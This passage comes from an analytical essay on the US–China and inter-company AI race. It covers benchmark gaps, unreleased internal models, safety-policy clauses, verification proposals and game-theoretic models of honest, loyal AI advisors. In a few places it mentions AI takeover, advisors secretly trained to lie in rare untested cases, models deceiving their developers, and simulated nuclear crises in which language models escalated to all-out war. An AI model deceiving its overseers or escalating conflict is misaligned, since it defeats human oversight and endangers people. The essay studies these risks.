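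The models predict that, when enmity is high, players who know they are level will choose Unsafe more often than level players who are left guessing, while leaders who know they are far ahead will choose it less often. In the 2026 experiment, the share of Unsafe choices had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points across players. By a rough calculation, 90 pairs in each of the four groups, or 720 people, would be enough to give about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. That is roughly twice as many people as finished the original race. If level players who could see each other's positions chose Unsafe no more often than those who could not, the argument for keeping capabilities secret would be much weaker.

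## What the present AI race shows

In late 2026, AI developers can measure one another's public products quite closely, but they know much less about the models their rivals keep for internal use. Observers also disagree about what the competing governments want. The race shows how some real competitors respond to news about each other, but because it is unfinished, it cannot show which responses end in disaster.

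### What anyone can measure

Anyone can pay to use a released model and score it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are even easier to study. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so people often use the lag between open and closed models as a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

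Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average from the research group Epoch AI and its own estimate based on data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

| Measure | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
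| Raschka, December 2026: Amazon's Ergo (American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's average, September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla's estimate, September 2026 | 4.4 months |

These figures describe released models. The gap between the countries can only be inferred from them, because companies on either side may have better unreleased models. The figures also depend on the choice of benchmark. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, since every benchmark is a product of its era.

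The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla calculates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can, given a lag of 4.4 months and a task length that doubles every 5.5 months. If progress became twice as fast, the same lag would let closed models handle tasks about three times as long as open ones could.

AI hardware is hard to hide. Epoch AI, which also tracks chip sales, estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Such figures show how much computing a company could do, but not what it is computing.

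Benchmarks probably show who is ahead better than they show how close anyone is to something dangerous. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on such benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecasts were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, two developers could know exactly how far apart they are and still badly misjudge how soon they need to be careful.

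### Models that developers keep to themselves

Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out how uncertain the estimated pace is. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times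 the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used a chart from the assessment to compare Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, whose scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

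A rival that saw only the public models could have missed the acceleration in AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone fit an account of steady progress with a single jump, at Mythos, but thinks this account does not fit once the internal models are included.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such evidence could speed up a rival by giving it methods to copy, or by showing it that it was close behind, which might lead it to cut corners to catch up. Anthropic's wording suggests it was mainly worried about copying, whereas the models of technology races are about rivals cutting corners when they learn they are close. A company could in principle disclose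 how capable its systems are while keeping its methods secret, although METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

True statements can also leave out a lot. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

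The assessment changed some outsiders' minds quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed down much. The most bullish of them had previously given this a 50 percent chance before 2029. Because they are forecasters, their reaction doesn't show whether the assessment also made any developer hurry.

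### Whether China's government is racing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as capable people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a country or company is racing to AGI if it makes its decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before others. By that definition, a country can spend heavily on AI without racing.

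American politicians talk openly about a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The US government's actions have been less consistent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for instance by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably not help its main rival buy computing power.

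The same paper argues that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, because there is neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese officials do not talk in public as though they were trying to get there first. It quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence was constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if their government fears falling behind. The Chinese government's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan fits the paper's argument, because it is mostly about using AI throughout the economy.

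Some evidence supports the opposite reading. In 2017 China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has said that its aim is AGI, and in September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba described a path to superintelligence. But wanting to lead in AI generally is different from wanting to build AGI first, and the government doesn't necessarily share these companies' ambitions.

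China's restraint is also hard to interpret because American export controls limit the chips it can buy. A government that wanted to race but lacked the chips might look much like one that did not want to race. Intentions are usually harder to observe than capabilities, so official silence about superintelligence is only weak evidence of what China intends.

On balance, the public evidence that China's government is racing for AGI is much weaker than American speeches suggest, though a race cannot be ruled out. If Chinese leaders hear that the United States is racing because it thinks they are, they may feel compelled to start, which would make the American belief true.

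### Reactions to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to the best American reasoning models on several benchmarks, and DeepSeek said it had trained R1's base model very cheaply. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

The heads of American AI companies treated the news about DeepSeek as a reason both to move faster and to slow their rival down. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that the company would "pull up some releases". Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with existing trends, and that the news made export controls on chips more important.

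Altman's promise is the clearest sign of hurry, but it is hard to tell how much difference DeepSeek made. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had said before R1 came out that it would do so within a couple of weeks. That April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some safety testers days to examine new models when they had once had months, but competition in general could explain this just as well as DeepSeek could.

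People may also have read too much into the benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think some 2026 Chinese models can do many of the tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If they are right, the alarm in early 2025 was premature even though the scores were accurate.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies allow them to relax their own safeguards if a rival is less careful. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had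 a similar clause, on the reasoning that relaxing its safeguards would add little to a serious danger a rival had already created.

These clauses make safeguards strategic complements, since a developer becomes more willing to be careless if its rival is. Accurate information about rivals' safeguards can therefore prevent a developer from relaxing its own because of a false rumour, but it can also allow carelessness to spread if a rival really is careless. OpenAI's conditions limit this spread, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

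Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. *Time* reported that the company had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. It promised instead to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In the models of technology races, a clear leader behaves in much the same way. But the promise offers little protection in a close race, and a developer that underestimates its lead may never decide that the promise requires it to slow down.

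### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November Amodei proposed legislation that, according to *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), would make developers wait before using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and possibly much longer later.

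That wait is almost as long as the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed. The comparison is rough, because developers could keep working with older models during the wait and their unreleased models give them some extra lead. Even so, if the wait applied to every new generation of models in only one country, foreign rivals could gradually catch up. A wait that applied to everyone would avoid this problem, but each side would need to know that the others were complying.

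Patel would also require developers to release the model to the public during the wait. Patel expects that the leading companies would otherwise stop releasing anything close to their best models, since they could put the effort of preparing a public product into the next model instead. Some people object that the best internal models are already too dangerous to release. Patel replies that if a model's safeguards cannot stop someone from using it to make a bioweapon, the model is certainly too dangerous to trust with building its successor.

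This reply is persuasive about models that might deceive their developers but weaker about misuse, because a company's own engineers are less likely than strangers to ask for help with a bioweapon. Public release would also give rivals a powerful tool, so Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do advanced AI research.

Brinton wants a simpler rule under which developers could use only publicly released models for internal research, and thinks the current delay before release needlessly intensifies the race. Theory partly supports this. Shorter delays would make a slower pace easier to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if releases revealed that two developers with no agreement to slow down were nearly level, each would have more reason to cut corners.

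Outside auditors could check a company's conduct without showing everything to its rivals. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, objecting, for example, to a staff survey's small sample and framing (METR 2026). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers share evidence about their internal incidents, whether their AI agents could cause serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up their research.

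Auditors face a version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, because the evidence that would best convince a rival may also help it compete. METR dealt with this by publishing its main conclusions and disclosing that redactions had affected the evidence. Readers then have to trust METR, and a Chinese company or government might not be willing to trust an American organisation that works with American developers.

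### Checking an agreement between countries

An agreement between the United States and China would need evidence that both could trust. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the training run that produced each snapshot, and inspectors would check those records against the snapshots on a sample of chips. Governments would also track who owned the chips, so that nobody could build a large hidden stock.

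A scheme like this might reveal a forbidden training run. Checking whether developers were observing Amodei's waiting period would be harder, because they can use the same chips and model to answer customers' questions or to do AI research. Inspectors would need to know what the model was working on, which is what companies most want to keep secret.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises two further doubts. States may refuse the monitoring an agreement would require, and better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary, untracked hardware. The second problem would limit how long verification works, but even a few years would give researchers more time to make the technology safe. According to the paper, collaboration on safety research might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail.

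### Arguments for and against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who that is, and some other country is racing or probably will. They model this view as a prisoner's dilemma. The first two rows below use their numbers, which they intend only as a ranking. The last two rows are based on an illustrative assumption that each country that races makes a catastrophe more likely, lowering both countries' payoffs by 1.5.

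| Payoff to one country | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| No added danger: race | 4 | 2 |
| No added danger: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Added danger: race | 2.5 | −1 |
| Added danger: hold back | 3 | −1.5 |

With the added danger, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 50 percent likely to race, so the evidence about China's aims matters a great deal. If the cost were below 1, the country should race even against a peaceful rival. If the cost were above 2, the country should hold back even if its rival races. People who agree about China's intentions can therefore still disagree about racing because they disagree about the danger.

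Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and preventive war. They note that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one should still worry about the others. This is a good reason to take the total danger seriously, but some of it would exist even if AGI arrived slowly, and only the danger that racing adds counts against racing.

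The strongest argument for racing is that a lead can be used to make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could give up part of a healthy lead to spend longer on making AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. If China were going to race anyway, the United States would lose this chance by holding back. Supporters also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that curing diseases sooner would save lives.

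In the race models, as Aschenbrenner argues, a leader can take more care if it is far enough ahead. But a lead of about three months would allow at most about three months of extra caution. The leader would also have to choose to use that time for safety, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe. Researchers do need advanced AI models to study, but they could study them for longer if the companies agreed on a slower pace.

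Aschenbrenner's plan also relies on China accepting defeat. According to the same paper, war is unlikely at present, partly because both countries have nuclear weapons and superintelligence is still theoretical, but the danger would grow if one side could clearly see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself very quickly. As in Powell's model of shifting power, the side falling behind might then prefer a terrible risk now to domination later. Many policymakers probably still regard superintelligence as science fiction, which leads them to neglect the danger of losing control of it but also gives them less reason to attack.

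## What well-informed AI advisors would tell competing principals

Leaders may increasingly ask an AI what a rival wants or can build. Suppose that two governments or companies in a race each have an AI advisor. Each government or company is a principal, meaning that it makes the decisions. Its advisor is honest, so it never says anything it believes is false, although it may refuse to answer. It is loyal, so it talks to outsiders only when that helps its principal. It is also very well informed, because it can study everything published about the race, everything its principal's spies and sensors collect, and all of its principal's records.

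AI advisors would be better informed about some subjects than others. Their effect on a race would depend on which facts they could provide, and on how each side behaved once it knew the other had an advisor too.

### What the advisors could find out

Nobody has yet observed a race between principals with advisors this good, so the entries in this table are inferences from the models and cases described so far.

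| Information | How easily an advisor could get it | Whether the rival's loyal advisor would hide it | Which way it moves a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: the rival's | Easily for released products, less easily for internal ones | Usually, unless the rival is so far ahead that the news would discourage competitors | Speeds up close races and often calms lopsided ones |
| Capability: the principal's own | Very easily | It has no say | Often speeds it up, because weak sides take fewer precautions |
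| Intentions | With difficulty | Yes if they are hostile; if they are peaceful, it would reveal them but might not be believed | Calms it if fear was exaggerated, speeds it up if trust was misplaced |
| Conduct | Easily with inspections, otherwise patchily | Yes if the rival is cheating, and sometimes if proof of compliance would expose other secrets | Calms it if the rival is holding back, speeds it up if not |
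| Technology: its dangers | Fairly easily, from published research and the principal's own tests | Sometimes | Alarming news usually calms it, reassuring news speeds it up |
| Technology: the value of a lead | Only as a forecast | Seldom | Calms it if a lead is worth less than the sides thought |

A loyal advisor might hide safety information even though an accident harms every side. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a side with an enmity of 1 considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, so it gains nothing by making the rival's project safer. Suppose enmity is 0.5, each side has an even chance of winning, and a new technique would raise the rival's chance of a safe result from 50 to 80 percent. Sharing the technique is then worth 0.075 to the side that discovered it, on a scale where its own safe victory is worth 1. A loyal advisor would recommend sharing the technique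 only if doing so did not help the rival win.

Accurate information about danger can also prevent accidents caused by honest disagreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even developers who try to act responsibly may disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may then determine the outcome. If five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 67 percent. If good advisors cut each developer's chance of error to 5 percent, the figure falls to 23 percent. It may fall to 5 percent if all five rely on the same advisor, but then no developer will object when that advisor is wrong.

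### How well models forecast technology

AI models have almost caught up with the best human forecasters on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported 2025 results from ForecastBench, which compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

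A later update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the institute also acknowledges that relying on that exercise makes the comparison less reliable.

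The forecasting website Metaculus found a similar improvement when it compared a team of ten leading bots with a team of ten professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03 against the professionals, where 0 is a tie. On yes-or-no questions, that score means the bots typically gave about 18 percent less probability to what happened than the professionals did. By spring 2026, the bots' score was −1.25, and a gap that small between the teams could easily be due to chance. Still, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

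Questions about scientific progress seem to be harder. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 was right 79 percent of the time when asked which of four possible methods would work. But it was right only 49 percent of the time about whether an advance would happen at all, which is no better than chance. Its predicted dates were nine and a half months too late on average.

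The models were better at dating advances in AI than in most other fields. Their average score in AI was equivalent to missing every date by about seven months, compared with 12 to 16 months in biology, chemistry, physics and medicine. An advisor that is off by seven months could still correctly identify which side is ahead if it makes the same error about both, but its principal might start taking precautions too late.

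An advisor could also help its principal decide which research to pursue. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), models proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs, some meant to improve them and some to make them worse. Five models then predicted the results.

| Model | Share of variation explained | Right about direction | Predicted size of a change, relative to its real size |
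|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 82% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 78% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 76% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 72% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 69% | 21% |

By a rough calculation, a principal who chose the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get about 70 percent of the gain from the best idea available, compared with 36 percent for Kimi K3's top choice. So two principals with different advisors might not be equally well informed. All five models underestimated large changes, a serious weakness in a race because a large unexpected improvement is what a principal would most want to know about. The experiments were small and based on old data-science competitions, so they are only indirect evidence about research at a leading AI company.

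### How well models judge intentions

One way to learn what a rival wants is to judge whether it is telling the truth. People do this barely better than chance. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of computer-based attempts to detect lies in text and found an average accuracy of 74.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Large language models did no better than much simpler methods.

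A detector this good would be useful if it worked on governments. The peaceful state described earlier sees a 40 percent chance that its rival is an aggressor and can hold back only if that chance is at most one in three. Suppose the rival says it is peaceful, and the detector is right 74.4 percent of the time about both truths and lies. If the detector classifies the statement as true, the state's estimate of the chance that its rival is an aggressor falls to 19 percent. But if the rival is peaceful, the detector still has a 26 percent chance of calling its statement a lie, which would raise the state's estimate to 66 percent.

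Real governments would be harder to judge. The studies most often used fake reviews, and only about 12 percent used statements that researchers could fully verify. A hostile government could also have its advisor rewrite its statements until they passed. An honest advisor would refuse, but the government could use another model. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) notes that automated rewording has already defeated lie detectors. In the example, the detector can no longer reassure the state enough once more than 56 percent of lies pass as true.

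Models can also judge a rival from its past behaviour. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, each model predicted its opponent's next move on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). In games without a deadline, the average error was 85 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini 3 Flash. The first two errors are fairly small on a scale where nuclear threats began at 125 and the use of nuclear weapons at 450.

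The predictions sometimes failed when they mattered most. In the last round of one game with a deadline, Gemini expected a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had a record of doing less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. In another game, GPT-5.2 saw that Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, but mistook this deliberate strategy for poor judgement. The models noticed the relevant facts about their opponents but misinterpreted them, much as the Admiralty did with the early German contracts.

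Correct beliefs about an opponent did not always bring peace either. The paper reports that conflict sped up when both sides found each other highly credible. All three models are now old, and later ones may judge rivals more accurately, but a more accurate reading of a real threat would not necessarily calm anyone.

### Would loyal advisors keep plans secret?

These results suggest that advisors would mostly supply information about capabilities and technology. An advisor can test a rival's products and run its own experiments without the rival's help, but the rival's plans may exist only in a few private conversations. The rival's own loyal advisor would help guard those plans, for example by finding leaks and checking public statements for clues. As with better satellites and sensors, each side might then learn that the race is close but not whether the other would stop.

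Loyalty is the weaker part of this argument. A loyal advisor would guard unreleased models as carefully as plans, so secrecy alone cannot explain why capabilities should be easier to discover than intentions. A peaceful principal also wants its rival to know that it is peaceful. Its advisor would say so, but the rival might not believe it, because a hostile government would want to give the same assurance.

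Honest advisors might solve that problem. If both sides could confirm that an advisor never lies and knows its principal's plans, its word would be proof of a kind governments have never been able to offer. A peaceful principal would let its advisor answer questions about its aims, so a refusal would suggest hostility. Even an imperfect assurance could be enough. In the example with a 40 percent chance of an aggressor, it would reassure the state sufficiently as long as no more than three quarters of aggressors could obtain a false assurance.

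This is speculative and would be hard to arrange. A government could keep its real plans from its advisor, or train the advisor to lie in rare cases that testers would be unlikely to find. Even an accurate assurance would not bind a later government.

Advisors could also help their principals interpret costly signals by using knowledge of a rival's capabilities to judge its intentions. In the earlier example, a rival cut its army, and the state's fear fell only from 40 to 31 percent because six in ten aggressors would have made the same cut. If an advisor could show from the rival's finances and military position that only three in ten aggressors would have made it, fear would fall to 18 percent. If the advisor found that nine in ten would have made it, fear would stay at 40 percent.

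An advisor may be most useful when it explains how its own principal looks to others. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two peaceful sides can stay in conflict because neither knows that the other misread its first move. An advisor could warn its principal that a planned test will look like preparation for an attack, or that a hostile reply was probably a response to an accident. It could do this without knowing the rival's secrets.

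Checking a rival's conduct depends more on access. An advisor could go through satellite images, chip records and inspectors' reports much faster than people can, and restraint is usually easier when a side notices sooner that its rival has slowed down. But the advisor could not tell from a data centre's power consumption what the computers inside were doing.

The prediction that advisors would tell principals more about capabilities and technology than about intentions seems right for the near future, mainly because peaceful intentions are hard to prove. It would probably no longer hold if rivals could verify each other's advisors.

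### When both sides have good advisors

Suppose two companies each know only their own capability. If each company's advisor then estimates the other's, both companies will know roughly how far apart their capabilities are. Each will also expect the other to know, because it knows the other has a good advisor. The information is then nearly public, even though neither has disclosed anything. If both companies use the same model, each can ask its own copy what the other has probably heard.

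In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, learning a rival's capability can greatly change how much safety a team chooses. Suppose the maximum capability and enmity are both 1. A team with a capability of 0.6 that does not know its rival's will choose a safety of 0.3. If its advisors reveal that the rival is at 0.55, the team will cut its safety to 0.05, but if the rival is at 0.1, the team will raise it to 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information, where each team knows only its own capability, only when decisiveness is high. Good advisors would therefore do the most harm late in a race, when everyone knows what remains to be done. Small errors in the advisors' estimates might help, because a team unsure exactly where its rival stands is less certain that a small cut in safety would win the race.

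An advisor can also reduce safety by telling its principal how strong the principal's own position is. In the same example, teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose a safety level of 0.5, but a team that learns its capability is only 0.2 cuts its safety level to 0.1. Real developers have an equally good reason to want this information, since they need to know when their systems are becoming dangerous. An advisor that could predict which experiments would work would tell them both how strong their position is and when their systems are becoming dangerous.

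Advice that reaches both sides may also bring no advantage to either. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two players who each search one of two places for a treasure and share it if both find it. If both search at random, each gets half of the treasure on average. If an advisor tells only one player where to look, that player's share rises to three quarters. If it tells both, each is back to half, but a player who then ignored the advice and searched at random would get only a quarter. In a race, both sides could end up worse off than before if the shared knowledge led them to cut corners.

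### A helpful advisor that does harm

Mattsson and colleagues also show that an advisor can harm its own principal while giving it correct advice in private. Their examples are single encounters between an attacker and a defender, so they prove that this can happen but not that it is common in races.

In the first example, the world is in one of two equally likely states. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and at the same time the attacker chooses left or right. The table lists the defender's payoff first.

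| | Attacker chooses left | Attacker chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an advisor, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker expects this and chooses right, and the defender gets 3.

Now suppose the defender has an advisor that knows the state and can reveal it privately. Whatever the attacker does, a correct guess is worth 1 more to the defender than declining, so the advisor reveals the state and the defender guesses correctly. But the attacker knows about the advisor, expects a correct guess and chooses left. The defender gets 2 instead of 3, and the attacker gets 1, as before.

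The advice itself is good. If the attacker did not know about the advisor, it would still choose right, and the defender would get 4. To recover its original 3, the defender would have to convince the attacker that the advisor was gone. If it dismissed the advisor quietly, the attacker would still choose left and the defender would get only 1. With these payoffs, the attacker chooses left whenever it thinks the defender is more than 50 percent likely to have an advisor, so once advisors are common, the attacker's response to them also hurts defenders without one.

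A similar effect seems possible in a technology race. If a developer expects its rival's advisor to choose much better experiments, it may cut corners to keep up even before the advisor has helped the rival.

### When silence looks like weakness

In the second example, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker does not know which, and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack.

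| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without an advisor, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from not attacking. It therefore makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether strong or weak.

Suppose an advisor knows the defender's strength and can publish proof of it. If the defender is strong, the advisor publishes proof, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. If the defender is weak, the advisor says nothing. But the attacker knows that a strong defender's advisor would have published proof, so it takes silence as a sign of weakness and makes a major attack. The defender then gets −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, while the attacker's rises from 1.5 to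 2.5.

The defender would do better to commit its advisor to silence in advance. The attacker could then learn nothing from the silence, and the defender would get 2 again. The defender has to commit before the advisor learns how strong the defender is, because a strong defender would gain by breaking its silence, and the attacker knows this.

Such a commitment is easier in the second example than in the first. A public disclosure is easy to detect, so a treaty or contract could set a penalty for it. In the first example, the advisor would have to promise never to tell its own principal what it knew, and a rival could hardly check whether it kept that promise.

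Silence may also be harmless if disclosure brings its own loss, for instance because proof of strength would expose secret methods. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theory of what company managers reveal, finds that this loss has to outweigh the benefit of disclosing. In the second example, a loss below 1 would not make silence safe, because a strong defender would still disclose. Between 1 and 3, the result depends on what the attacker expects. If the attacker expects all defenders to stay silent, silence is safe, but if it treats silence as weakness, strong defenders will accept the loss and disclose, and weak ones will suffer. Above 3, even a strong defender would stay silent.

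A less capable advisor may also be better for the defender than a perfect one. Suppose a strong defender's advisor has a 40 percent chance of being unable to prove that strength, and the attacker knows this. If the defender offers no proof, the attacker puts the chance that it is strong at 29 percent, which is enough to make a major attack too risky. The defender now gets 2.3 on average, more than with no advisor and far more than the −3.5 it gets with one that can always prove its strength.
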